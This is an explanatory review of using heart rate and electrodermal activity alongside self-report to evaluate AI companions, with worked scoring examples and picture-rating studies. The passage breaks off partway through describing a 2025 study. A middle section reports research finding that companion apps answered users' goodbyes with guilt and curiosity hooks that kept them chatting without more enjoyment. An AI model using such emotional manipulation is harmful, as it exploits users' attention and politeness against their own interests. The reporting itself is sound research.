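# Heart rate and electrodermal activity as evidence of how users feel when AI companions are evaluated

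## Why look beyond what users say about an AI companion?

An AI companion is a chatbot or animated agent that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Examples include Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Talkie, and some people use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) reported that Replika had 2.5 million users, Chai had 4 million and the Chinese service XiaoIce had 660 million. They also reported that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with the AI.

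Evaluations of AI companions rely mostly on self-report, meaning any answer a person gives about their own feelings or life. Physical measurements could provide other evidence. A sensor on the chest or wrist can measure heart rate, and electrodes on the fingers can measure electrodermal activity (EDA), the changes in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweat glands. Whether these measurements could check a user's answers depends partly on what researchers ask, how they score the answers, and where those scores are wrong.

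### What evaluators ask

In the simplest design, people rate a feeling, talk to the companion, and rate the feeling again. De Freitas and colleagues used this design in April 2023 with paid online participants. One group chatted for fifteen minutes with a bot built on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model now long out of date. Participants rated statements such as "I feel left out", from a three-item loneliness scale, and the separate statement "I feel lonely". Among the 54 people in the chatbot group, average loneliness fell from 33.51 to 26.75 on a 100-point scale. It fell about as much, from 38.40 to 31.29, among people who talked to another person, and rose from 41.19 to 46.10 among people who sat alone with their thoughts.

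Other researchers ask users about their lives more broadly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI. They scored each person's wellbeing from six questionnaire items on life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and sense of belonging.

These studies measured different things. Affect is how a person feels at the moment, and it can change within a minute of conversation. Wellbeing is how a person's life is going over weeks or longer, including mood, loneliness and relationships. An evening's chat might improve affect without changing wellbeing, or might even reduce wellbeing if it replaced a call to a friend. Loneliness is hard to classify as one or the other. De Freitas and colleagues treated it as a passing state, while Zhang and colleagues treated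 it as part of wellbeing.

### From feelings to numbers

Psychologists commonly describe affect with two quantities. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and felt arousal is how activated or calm a person says they feel. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) placed feelings around a circle, with valence running from left to right and arousal from bottom to top. Each feeling has an angle, measured from pure pleasure at 0°. Students' judgements put the word "excited" at 48.6°, in the upper right, where feelings are pleasant and activated. Russell placed distress, which is unpleasant and activated, at 135° in the upper left. The students' judgements put "calm" at 316.2°, in the pleasant and quiet lower right, and "bored" between "depressed" and "droopy" in the lower left, where feelings are unpleasant and low in energy.

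A feeling at angle θ on a circle of radius one has valence cos θ and arousal sin θ. Calm, for example, has a valence of 0.72 and an arousal of −0.69.

The circle came from several tests. In one, Russell asked 36 students to arrange eight kinds of feeling around a circle, with opposites facing each other and similar feelings close together. Eight items can be arranged around a circle in 2,520 ways, ignoring rotation and mirror images, and ten of the students produced exactly the order he had predicted. He then had 343 students rate how well each adjective in a long list described their feelings that day. Two dimensions accounted for 45.8% of the variation in the 28 words he analysed, and the layout was much the same. So the model captures a large share, but far from all, of what people report about their feelings.

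Two instruments turn this picture into scores. The first is the Self-Assessment Manikin, which Bradley and Lang presented in *Measuring emotion* (1994). Respondents look at rows of cartoon figures and mark the one in each row that fits how they feel. In the valence row, the figures run from frowning to smiling. In the arousal row, they run from sleepy to wide awake, with a growing explosion in the middle of the body. In the dominance row, they increase in size. Each row has five figures, and respondents can also mark the gaps between them, so scores run from 1 to 9.

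Betella and Verschure (2016), in *The Affective Slider*, reported that people in their laboratory often asked what the Manikin's figures meant, even after hearing the official instructions, which run to more than 500 words. Their replacement, a pair of on-screen sliders, needs no instructions. Across 1,178 photographs, the average slider ratings correlated with the average Manikin ratings at .85 for pleasure and .86 for arousal, which suggests that the choice of rating tool matters less than the question people are asked.

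The second instrument, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), uses twenty words. In *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988) chose ten for positive affect, such as "interested", "excited", "proud" and "active", and ten for negative affect, such as "upset", "guilty", "scared" and "jittery". Respondents rate each word from 1 to 5 for a stated period, such as the present moment or the past year. The researcher then adds up the ratings for each set, so each total is between 10 and 50, according to Brandeis University's scoring sheet.

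PANAS totals are easy to misread, because "positive affect" here does not mean pleasantness. As *There is no happiness in positive affect* explains, the two PANAS dimensions are Russell's axes turned by 45 degrees. Positive affect runs from excited down to sluggish, and negative affect runs from distressed down to relaxed. In terms of the circle:

positive affect = (valence + arousal) / √2

negative affect = (arousal − valence) / √2

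If a companion moves someone from distress, at 135°, to calm, at 316.2°, negative affect drops from 1 to about −1, while positive affect rises only from 0 to 0.02. An evaluator who reported only the positive scale would conclude that the companion had done nothing, even though it had brought the relief a distressed user would hope for.

People who rate their arousal while looking at a picture may simply be rating how strongly they feel. In *Are Valence and Arousal Separable in Emotional Experience?*, Kron, Pilkiw and colleagues (2015) showed 72 photographs to 30 students, who rated pleasure, displeasure and arousal on separate scales. For each picture, the sum of the pleasure and displeasure ratings correlated with the arousal ratings at .88, about as closely as arousal ratings from one occasion correlate with those from another. The finding concerns brief reactions to pictures, and Kron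 and colleagues allow that someone climbing the stairs can feel aroused without feeling good or bad. They also warn that researchers use the word "arousal" both for a rating and for activity in the nervous system. Here, "felt arousal" means the rating, and "bodily arousal" means activation of the body as sensors measure it, whatever its cause.

### How self-report can mislead

Participants try to work out what a study is about. Someone who rates their loneliness before and after chatting with a friendly bot can guess how the rating is expected to change, and may adjust their answer without meaning to. De Freitas and colleagues removed the visible before-and-after comparison in a later study by asking for a rating only after the chat, and they still found the effect on loneliness. That makes guessing a less likely explanation for their result, though participants who have just chatted with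 an AI companion can still guess what the researchers hope to hear.

The researchers also excluded 305 of the 601 people they had recruited because they failed comprehension checks. Most of the 305 had wrongly described the questions they were asked, and the researchers suspected that asking about loneliness twice had confused them. The results stayed the same when these participants were included, but such a high failure rate shows how loosely some respondents read a questionnaire.

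Users may also report what they think they should feel instead of what they do feel. To guard against this, Kron and colleagues told participants to keep what they felt apart from what "one should feel" about a picture, and to press zero if they detected no feeling at all. Users seldom get such careful instructions in evaluations of companions, and they can easily guess how they are expected to feel about a sympathetic chatbot. Even willing and careful users may misread their own emotions. Penn State's *Measuring and Manipulating Emotions*, a textbook chapter, lists this criticism of all self-report, which is that researchers assume people can read their own emotions accurately.

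Memory also distorts what users report. When Watson and colleagues varied the period that people had to rate, average scores tended to rise with its length. Negative affect averaged 14.8 for "right now" and 22.1 for the past year, while positive affect rose from 29.7 to 36.2. They attribute this to people having more chances to feel something strongly over a longer period. That is a reasonable way to answer, but it means that a rating of the past few weeks is not the average of the moments in them, because strong episodes count for more. A user who had one wonderful conversation and twenty forgettable ones may report a good month with the app.

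People also misjudge how they will feel. In the loneliness experiment, participants predicted before the chat how they would feel after it. On a combined measure of feeling lonelier and less connected, the chatbot group predicted 43.56 but reported 34.46. Asking people whether a companion would help them is therefore a poor substitute for having them try it.

Users' descriptions of their own use are also hard to rely on. Of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 11.8% chose companionship on a multiple-choice question about their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the chatbot in their own words. Among the 237 who donated their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' language model classified as companionship. Some of this gap arises because people can have such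 a conversation without companionship being their main reason for using chatbots, and people who donate their chats may differ from those who don't. Still, an evaluator who relied on the multiple-choice question alone would have missed most of the companionship.

Attachment is the bias most specific to AI companions. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a partner may feel that a low rating is disloyal, or may fear that it will lead the company to change or withdraw the character. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on Replika users who saw their chatbot as a sentient partner with emotional needs and felt obligations towards it. It is not known how much such feelings affect questionnaire answers, but they probably make them more favourable.

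Researchers also have to decide when to ask users how they felt. To learn how a user felt at a particular line of dialogue, they can interrupt the conversation or wait until the end and rely on the user's memory. Even asking the user to rate their feelings on two sliders once a minute would interrupt a fifteen-minute chat fifteen times, and the user would no longer be having the kind of conversation the researchers wanted to study.

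### What only the user can supply

Evaluations still need self-report. De Freitas and colleagues adopt the definition of loneliness as a gap between the social connection a person has and the connection they want, and only that person can say how much they want. Life satisfaction is similar, because it is the person's own judgement. If a sensor reading contradicted such an answer, the conflict would need explaining, but the reading alone would not be enough to reject the answer.

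Self-report scales are also decent instruments by ordinary standards. Each ten-word half of PANAS had an internal consistency between .84 and .90 for every time period that Watson and colleagues tested. Self-reports can separate feelings that may look alike from outside. Fear, anger and excitement are all in the upper half of the circle, but people can usually say which one they feel.

### Messages that hold users at the point of goodbye

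App companies can measure how long people stay more easily than they can collect questionnaire answers, but long sessions don't necessarily mean that users are enjoying themselves. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested whether staying longer reflects enjoyment at the point where a user says goodbye.

The researchers first audited six apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and coded them for manipulation. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, some implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and some hinted at something worth staying for. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one such tactic, with rates ranging from 13.5%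 for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers present as a wellness product, produced none. Since the "user" was a model that had sent only a few messages, the figures describe how the apps respond to new users and may not hold for long-standing ones.

An experiment with 1,161 US adults followed. Each talked for fifteen minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie, picked a farewell from a short menu, and received one of six randomly assigned replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. After a plain, kind goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed 16 seconds, compared with 3.60 messages and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing." The other four tactics, including a line in which Jessie grabs the user by the arm, also kept people longer than the plain goodbye, though none worked as well as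 that message.

A further experiment, with 1,160 people, tested why the hook works. Participants rated how they had felt just after the chatbot's reply, on 100-point scales. After a fifteen-minute chat, curiosity averaged 67.70 with the hook and 52.45 with an ordinary goodbye. Enjoyment averaged 56.79 with the hook and 57.65 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Five-minute chats gave the same pattern. People stayed because they wanted to hear the rest, though they expected no more pleasure from it than people who got the ordinary goodbye.

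The enjoyment items measured expected enjoyment. They asked whether, at the moment of the reply, it had seemed that continuing would be fun, and participants never rated the extra minutes themselves. Participants also answered from memory after the whole chat was over. They were paid and had never talked to Jessie before, so the companion had no shared history to use. The result is still strong enough to show that a message can hold a person's attention without any gain in enjoyment, so minutes and message counts cannot replace asking people how they feel.

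Politeness may also distort what users report about a companion. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that had continued after the chatbot replied manipulatively to a goodbye. In 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 42.8% the participant was polite about it. One person assured a chatbot that kept pleading that it had been "more than enough". If people soften their words to a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier, they may well soften their rating of one they have talked to every night for a year.

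One participant also posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply to Reddit, where others who had taken the same study called the chatbot clingy and possessive. Future volunteers who read such threads can learn what to expect. In later experiments, the researchers added an open question about what participants thought the study was for.

### The case for bodily signals

Heart rate and EDA appeal to evaluators because they seem to avoid several of these problems. A sensor records continuously, so users don't have to stop the conversation to report their feelings or recall them afterwards. The readings are time-stamped, so a researcher can match them to the chat log and look at the seconds after a particular message arrived. Users can change a rating to please a researcher or defend a companion, but sensor readings are harder to fake because few people can make their palms sweat on request.

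In the farewell experiment, recording heart rate and electrodermal activity would have captured participants' responses at the moment "one more thing" appeared on the screen, which they could only describe later. But if curiosity affects the body much as enjoyment does, the hook would produce a strong response that an evaluator could mistake for enjoyment, even though participants rated it as no more enjoyable than a plain goodbye. Bodily signals can therefore be ambiguous even when they aren't distorted by a wish to flatter. Sensors also pick up a good deal of interference, which is why, as Betella and Verschure point out, researchers usually record bodily signals alongside self-report rather than in place of it.

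One question is whether heart rate and electrodermal activity show how a user feels in the moment. To do that, they would have to track valence or felt arousal closely enough to show when a user's answer is doubtful. Experiments are needed to find out how well the signals agree with users' reports in practice.

The second question is whether they reveal wellbeing, and a yes to the first would not settle it. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall, while those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially when they used them heavily. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether the companionship or the low wellbeing came first. Trials that run for weeks can give better evidence of cause and effect, but they also depend on questionnaires. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social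 Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks, and the participants reported less loneliness. They reported this while seeing more people in person, a change that no recording of a single chat would capture.

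## How do the heart and the skin produce these signals, and how are they scored?

Heart rate and EDA both depend on the autonomic nervous system, the nerves that regulate the heart, glands and other organs without conscious control. Generally, its sympathetic branch prepares the body for effort and its parasympathetic branch supports rest and recovery. Both branches act on the heart, but only sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands behind EDA. A rise in skin conductance is therefore easier to trace to one branch than a rise in heart rate is.

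### From nerve to sweat gland

Electrodes on the fingers or palm register the activity of the eccrine glands, which produce watery sweat and are especially dense on the palms and soles. Sweat contains salt and conducts electricity, so a small current passes more easily between the electrodes when the glands are active. The sympathetic fibres that reach these glands fire in short bursts. In *Analytic measures for quantification of arousal from spontaneous skin conductance fluctuations*, Bach, Friston and Dolan (2010) put the length of a spontaneous burst at about 500 to 1,000 milliseconds and noted that stronger bursts recruit proportionately more glands.

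Each burst leaves a lopsided bump in the recording, which rises steeply and falls more slowly. *Dynamic causal modeling of spontaneous fluctuations in skin conductance* (Bach, Daunizeau and colleagues, 2011) describes one explanation, in which the pores of the sweat ducts open and close quickly, causing the rise and the start of the fall. The sweat left on the skin takes longer to evaporate, which would explain the slower part of the fall.

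Gerster, Namer and colleagues (2017), in *Testing a linear time invariant model for skin conductance responses*, examined how the skin responds to nerve activity by reanalysing data from four volunteers. The volunteers' arms had been numbed at the armpit, which stopped natural nerve signals from reaching the hand. An electrode in a nerve near the wrist then delivered artificial bursts at known times. The researchers fitted a simple model in which every burst produces a response of the same shape and overlapping responses add up. When bursts were at least about 1.7 seconds apart, the model explained about 95% of the variation in the skin signal. At faster rates, the skin responded strongly for a few seconds and then much more weakly.

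The 95% figure depends on letting response size vary from burst to burst. When the researchers assumed a constant size, a single model for all participants explained at most 19.5% of the variation. The electrode may have reached different fibres each time, so the glands may be more consistent than this suggests. Even so, researchers can't assume that a response twice as large came from a nerve burst twice as strong.

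### Reading the skin conductance trace

Skin conductance is measured in microsiemens (µS). Conductance is the inverse of resistance, so 10 µS corresponds to 100,000 ohms. The slowly changing background is the skin conductance level (SCL), and each brief rise above it is a skin conductance response (SCR). Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, give a typical SCL of 2 to 20 µS. A typical SCR rises for one to three seconds and then takes two to ten seconds to lose half its height.

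A skin conductance response (SCR) usually begins one to three seconds after the event that triggers it, so a researcher would look for one that starts within that window after a companion's message appears. The timing is less certain for a long message, because the user may need several seconds to reach the words that trigger the response.

Very small rises may be electrical noise, so researchers count only those above a minimum size, commonly between 0.01 and 0.05 µS. The choice of threshold can change the count considerably. If a minute of recording contains rises of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.30 µS, a threshold of 0.01 µS gives four responses, while a threshold of 0.05 µS gives two.

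People also produce SCRs when nothing in particular has happened, typically one to three times a minute at rest and more often when they are aroused. Some of these spontaneous responses will follow a message by chance. At three a minute, one will start within a given two-second window about 10% of the time. A single SCR after a message is therefore weak evidence that the message caused it, and researchers need many messages, or many users, to show a connection.

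Researchers can average response size over the responses alone or over all messages. If a user responds to three messages out of ten, and each response measures 0.2 µS, the average is 0.2 µS per response but 0.06 µS per message. Researchers can also measure the area under the trace. Bach, Friston and Dolan show that, under the same simple model, the responses add an area proportional to their number multiplied by their average size. A user with six responses of 0.1 µS would therefore get the same score as a user with two responses of 0.3 µS.

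### Separating the background from the responses

Responses often overlap, because a new one can begin long before the last has faded. In *gmsEDA* (2026), Chen, MacQueen and colleagues describe the shape of a single response with a standard formula:

f(t) = 2(e^(−t/τ₁) − e^(−t/τ₂))

Here t is the time in seconds since the response began, τ₁ controls the slow fall and τ₂ controls the fast rise. With their example values of 10 and 1, the curve peaks after 2.6 seconds and takes another 8 seconds to fall to half its height. If two identical events occur four seconds apart, the second response starts when the first is still at 94% of its peak. A researcher who measured the second response from the dip before it to its peak would underestimate its height by about 17%, because the first response keeps falling while the second rises.

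Decomposition algorithms try to undo this overlap. Most start from an equation like the one that Chen and colleagues use:

recorded signal = background + (response shape ∗ events) + noise

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here means placing a copy of the response curve at each event, scaling it to the event's size, and adding the copies together. The algorithm has to find the background and the events from the recorded signal and an assumed response shape.

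The equation has many solutions, including one that treats the whole trace as background with no events at all. The algorithms therefore need extra assumptions, usually that the background changes slowly and that events are fairly rare. cvxEDA, the most common choice in recent work on stress, fits a smooth curve to the background. sparsEDA relies more heavily on the assumption that events are rare, which helps to locate distinct responses but can remove weak ones.

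A knocked electrode can make the signal jump and break these assumptions. To handle these jumps, Chen and colleagues analyse several recordings together, or overlapping pieces of one recording, and use the patterns that the backgrounds share. On data from 23 people, their method matched more of the known events than sparsEDA and another widely used package, and produced fewer false peaks.

The order of the processing steps can matter as much as the algorithm. Liu and Ning compared three algorithms on five datasets covering 95 people, testing how well classifiers could use each algorithm's output to tell stressful periods from non-stressful ones. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.407 with cvxEDA, 0.352 with sparsEDA and 0.301 with ospEDA. But they had first rescaled each recording to have a mean of zero, which made many conductance values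 negative. ospEDA replaces negative background values with zero, and its background was all zeros in 60% of the 30-second windows. This is a good reason not to combine that rescaling with ospEDA's default settings, but it doesn't show that ospEDA would do worse on data still in microsiemens.

### How two sets of nerves set one heart rate

A heart without any nerve supply would still beat, because its natural pacemaker, the sinoatrial node, generates its own rhythm. Sympathetic activity speeds up this rhythm, and parasympathetic activity, which arrives through the vagus nerve, slows it down. Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues (2024), in *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies*, give the example of a typical 40-year-old at rest. The pacemaker alone would produce a beat every 600 milliseconds, or 100 beats a minute. Sympathetic activity shortens that interval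 by 35 ms and parasympathetic activity lengthens it by 280 ms:

600 − 35 + 280 = 845 ms, or 71 beats a minute

Other combinations produce the same heart rate. If sympathetic activity shortened the interval by 135 ms and parasympathetic activity lengthened it by 380 ms, the heart would still beat 71 times a minute, although both branches would be more active. Changes in heart rate are also ambiguous. A user's heart may speed up during a chat because sympathetic activity rose, parasympathetic activity fell, or both.

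Heart rate is harder to interpret because the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches do not always move in opposite directions. In *Correlation of sympathetic and parasympathetic nervous system activity*, Weissman and Mendes (2021) measured both branches in 325 adults who rested, then gave a speech to evaluators, did mental arithmetic or answered questions, and then recovered. They estimated sympathetic activity from the time between the electrical signal for a heartbeat and the opening of the aortic valve, which shortens as sympathetic activity rises. They estimated parasympathetic activity from the part of the heart's variation that follows breathing. Overall, the two branches moved in opposite directions, but during recovery parasympathetic activity was above its resting level while sympathetic activity was still raised. A heart rate close to normal then could reflect activity in both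 branches rather than a calm body.

The parasympathetic branch also acts faster than the sympathetic branch. Parasympathetic signals change the timing of the same heartbeat or the next one, whereas sympathetic signals take effect after about 1.7 seconds and build up slowly. Variation from one beat to the next therefore comes mainly from the parasympathetic branch. Much of it follows breathing, as the heart speeds up a little when a person breathes in and slows down when they breathe out.

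### Recording heartbeats

Electrocardiography (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, usually on the chest or limbs. Each beat produces a sharp spike called the R wave, and software measures the time from one R wave to the next. Quigley and colleagues recommend taking 1,000 readings a second, which locates each R wave to within one millisecond. At 250 readings a second, the error can reach four milliseconds.

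Optical pulse sensing, or photoplethysmography, shines light into the skin, often at the finger or wrist. Each heartbeat sends a pulse of blood through the vessels, which changes how much light reaches a detector. The peaks of this signal are rounder than R waves, so they are harder to time exactly. The pulse also takes time to travel from the heart, and that time changes as blood vessels tighten or relax, so equal intervals between R waves can appear as unequal intervals at the wrist. These small errors largely cancel out in the average heart rate of a person sitting still, but they affect measures of variation more, and movement makes the errors worse.

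### From beat intervals to heart rate and RMSSD

Suppose a sensor records four intervals between heartbeats: 800, 820, 790 and 810 ms. Their average is 805 ms. A minute is 60,000 ms, so the heart rate is 60,000 / 805, or about 74.5 beats a minute.

Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in the intervals between heartbeats. A common score is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. If the differences from each interval to the next are 20, −30 and 20 ms, their squares are 400, 900 and 400. These average 566.7, and the square root of that is about 23.8 ms.

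RMSSD depends on the order of the intervals as well as their spread. If the same four intervals come in the order 790, 800, 810 and 820 ms, the heart rate is unchanged, but every successive difference is now 10 ms, so RMSSD falls to 10 ms. Researchers use RMSSD as a sign of parasympathetic influence on the heart because it is sensitive to rapid change. Quigley and colleagues note that drugs that block the vagus nerve's effect abolish RMSSD, but warn that in people who breathe slowly it may reflect both branches. They advise against another popular score, the ratio of slow to fast variation in the intervals, which some researchers treat as the balance between the two branches. The slow variation mixes sympathetic and parasympathetic effects.

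An RMSSD of 23.8 ms is ordinary. *Validity of (Ultra-)Short Recordings for Heart Rate Variability Measurements* (Munoz, van Roon and colleagues, 2015) reports a median of 24.5 ms among 3,387 Dutch adults, with the middle half between 17.1 and 35.1 ms. But four intervals would be far too few in practice. They last only 3.2 seconds, which is less than one full breath for many adults at rest, so the result would depend on whether the person was breathing in or out.

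A single error would also ruin such a short recording. If the sensor missed the beat between the second and third intervals, it would record 800, 1,610 and 810 ms, and RMSSD would jump from 23.8 to 805 ms. An error has less effect in a longer recording, but one missed beat in two minutes of similar heartbeats would still raise RMSSD to roughly 97 ms, about four times its true value. Researchers therefore inspect the intervals and correct errors before they calculate anything.

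The recording length needed depends on the purpose. Munoz and colleagues compared short extracts with full recordings of four to five minutes. RMSSD from a single ten-second extract had a correlation of about .86 with RMSSD from the full recording. The correlation was .94 for the average of three such extracts and .99 for a two-minute extract. The extracts came from the same recordings they were compared with, which raises the correlations somewhat. However, a simulation showed that this overlap could not explain the agreement. In *Long-term association of ultra-short heart rate variability with cardiovascular events* (2023), 15-second extracts from 1,337 people had a correlation of .84 with six-minute recordings.

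These results are about ranking people by their usual RMSSD. The Dutch participants lay still in a quiet room and were not allowed to talk. Detecting whether one message changed one user's RMSSD is harder, because the change may be smaller than the ordinary variation between one ten-second stretch and the next. Quigley and colleagues suggest about 30 seconds to a minute for measuring the variation linked to breathing, and by then a conversation has usually moved on. For single messages, SCRs are a better measure than RMSSD, which is better suited to whole stretches of a chat.

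Heart rate can be misleading when researchers compare changes, because the same change in the interval between beats can produce different changes in heart rate. Shortening the interval by 100 ms raises heart rate by 6.7 beats a minute if the interval starts at 1,000 ms, but by 20 if it starts at 600 ms. Parasympathetic nerve activity has a nearly straight-line relationship with the interval, so Quigley and colleagues often prefer the interval to heart rate for drawing conclusions about the nerves.

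### Comparing people with different bodies

A user with an SCL of 12 µS during a chat is not necessarily more aroused than one with an SCL of 5 µS, because people differ in their skin and in how many of their sweat glands are active, and electrode placement also matters. Resting heart rate and RMSSD vary with age, sex, fitness and medication. In the Dutch sample, older people tended to have lower RMSSD (a correlation of −.28).

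Baseline correction removes part of this problem. The researcher measures each person at rest and subtracts the result from the value during the chat. If the first user started at 4 µS and the second at 11.5 µS, their SCLs rose by 1 µS and 0.5 µS, so the user with the lower level had the larger increase.

How well the correction works depends on the baseline. Someone who is nervous about the experiment may have a high SCL while waiting for it to start, and their SCL may then fall during the chat because they have settled in. People whose baseline was unusually high by chance will also tend to show a drop later, whatever the companion does. Quigley and colleagues add that the size of a change can depend on the starting level, and they ask researchers to check for this when comparing groups.

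Baseline correction also leaves differences in range. A rise of 1 µS may be large for one person and trivial for another. Within-person standardising deals with this by expressing each reading in terms of that person's own variation:

standardised value = (reading − person's mean) / person's standard deviation

For a user with a mean of 5 µS and a standard deviation of 0.5 µS, a reading of 6 µS has a standardised score of 2. For a user with a mean of 12 µS and a standard deviation of 2 µS, a reading of 14 µS has a score of only 1, although it is further from the mean in microsiemens. In one study that Liu and Ning review, standardising the measurements for each person raised the accuracy of stress detection from 85.3% to 94.7%.

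Standardising also loses information. Every person has a mean of zero and the same spread, so a user who was gripped throughout and one who was bored throughout may look alike. This is a particular problem when researchers compare two companions. If a user talks to one on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the researcher standardises each day separately, the average for both companions will be zero, however the user responded. Calculating a single mean and standard deviation from both days preserves the difference, but the researcher must still keep the electrodes and conditions similar.

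### People who show few or no responses

A minority of people produce hardly any SCRs, even to events they find startling or moving. Some have few active sweat glands or cold, dry hands. Others take medicines that block acetylcholine, the chemical that carries the signal from nerve to sweat gland. A badly attached electrode can produce the same flat trace, so researchers often check the equipment first by asking the participant to take a sharp, deep breath or by playing a sudden noise. Either one normally causes a response.

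A flat trace from such a person doesn't show that a conversation left them unmoved. Standardising can also make noise look like a response, because it divides by a very small standard deviation. If the standard deviation of a user's conductance is only 0.01 µS, electrical noise of 0.02 µS becomes a standardised value of 2, the same as the 1 µS rise in the example above.

Leaving out non-responders avoids false readings, but the results then apply only to people whose skin responds. Keeping them in as zeros lowers the group average and treats a missing response as a sign of calm. Researchers can report the results both ways and state how many people they classed as non-responders. They should also set the rule for this classification before they see the data, because otherwise they could drop users whose recordings contradict the result they expect. If a user has no SCRs, heart rate may still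 be usable, but researchers cannot use EDA to check what that user says about a companion.

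## Do the signals show arousal, valence or particular emotions?

Researchers have mostly studied this question by showing people pictures while recording their heart rate and skin conductance. Many use the International Affective Picture System, a collection of pictures that large groups of people have rated for valence and arousal. An experimenter can use the ratings to pick some pictures that are pleasant and exciting and others that are pleasant and calm, then see which signals differ between the two sets.

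### Skin conductance and arousal

In *Looking at pictures* (1993), Lang and colleagues showed people colour photographs for six seconds each. Skin conductance responses tended to be larger for the photographs that people rated as more arousing. Ratings of pleasantness were instead related to activity in the muscles used to smile and frown. People also found the arousing photographs more interesting and chose to look at them for longer. So when a user has a large skin conductance response to a companion's message, an evaluator can't assume that the message moved them, because it may only have interested them.

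Winton, Putnam and Krauss (1984), in *Facial and Autonomic Manifestations of the Dimensional Structure of Emotion*, compared both signals with pleasantness. They showed 25 slides to male students and analysed the responses of 20 of the students. After looking at a slide for ten seconds, each student rated its pleasantness from 1 to 7. For each type of slide, the table gives the average rating, the average skin conductance response in the first five seconds, and the change in heart rate four seconds after the slide appeared.

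| Type of slide | Pleasantness | Skin response (µS) | Heart rate (beats a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 5.83 | 1.16 | +4.10 |
| Landscapes | 5.84 | 0.37 | +1.25 |
| People at leisure | 4.70 | 0.49 | +1.35 |
| Unusual images | 4.35 | 0.62 | +1.72 |
| Severe injuries | 1.43 | 0.98 | −0.82 |

Photographs of burns and mutilation produced almost as large a skin response as sexual photographs of women. A reading of about 1 µS could therefore come from a slide that a student enjoyed or from one he found very unpleasant. The students rated the landscapes as pleasant as the sexual slides, but their responses to the sexual slides were three times as large. When the researchers grouped the responses by each student's own ratings, conductance was again highest at both ends of the pleasantness scale. This fits Kron and colleagues' finding that ratings of arousal rise with both pleasure and displeasure.

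The high point at the pleasant end depends on the sexual slides, which came from *Playboy*. Across the other four types, the average response fell steadily as pleasantness rose, from 0.98 to 0.37 µS. With ordinary, mildly pleasant material, an evaluator might find that conductance falls as people feel better. It is less clear whether women respond the same way. Winton and colleagues mention a later study that found the same pattern in women of normal weight but not in obese women.

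### Heart rate and pleasantness

Heart rate looked more promising as a measure of valence. Winton and colleagues found that it rose more for slides the students rated as more pleasant. But the effect was small and brief. Heart rate dipped when a slide appeared, peaked about four seconds in, and dipped again as the student waited to speak. Only the peak varied with the type of slide, and it differed by about five beats a minute between the sexual slides and the injuries. Earlier researchers who had averaged heart rate over ten beats or ten seconds had found no response to such slides, probably because the averaging hid it. Averaging over a companion's whole reply could hide it too.

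Heart rate in the table also didn't always rise with liking. The students liked the landscapes more than the unusual images, but their hearts sped up slightly less for the landscapes. Their hearts sped up more for the sexual slides than for the three milder types taken together, but that difference could have been due to chance. The clearest difference was between the slides of injuries and all the others, so heart rate may have distinguished horrible slides from the rest without measuring finer degrees of pleasantness.

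Attention also slows the heart. Winton and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment in which Libby, Lacey and Lacey found that heart rate slowed more for less pleasant slides, but also for more interesting ones. A user whose heart slows after a companion's message may have disliked the message or found it interesting.

Most later experiments found the effect in the same direction. *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds* (Brouwer, van Wouwe and colleagues, 2013) lists eleven studies in which heart rate was higher during pleasant pictures or sounds than during unpleasant ones. It then tests whether the effect lasts longer than a few seconds, as it would need to in order to be useful in most conversations.

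In one study, eleven people looked at pictures, listened to sounds, or did both at once, in two-minute blocks that each contained one kind of material, such as pleasant and exciting or unpleasant and calm. Technical faults reduced each analysis to ten people. Heart rate was higher in the pleasant blocks than in the unpleasant ones (p = 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if pleasantness had no effect), but lower in the more arousing blocks (p < 0.01). In a person who is happily excited, these two effects would move heart rate in opposite directions. Skin conductance rose with arousal (p < 0.01), but pleasantness had no clear effect on it.

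The effect of arousal on heart rate shrank in the second minute, while its effect on conductance kept growing, which makes conductance the better choice for longer stretches of a chat. However, the researchers had chosen the material using other people's published ratings, and the participants' own ratings of arousal differed clearly only for the unpleasant pictures. Conductance therefore followed how arousing the researchers meant the material to be, which may not be how aroused these participants felt.

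A more recent experiment found no overall link between heart rate and pleasantness. Takahashi, Kaneko and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of individual and synchronized activities of ankle plantarflexors during quiet standing*, mainly studied how emotion affects the calf muscles. They recorded heart rate and electrodermal activity to check that their pictures had evoked emotion. They analysed data from 21 men, who stood still and looked at four sets of twelve pictures for 72 seconds per set.

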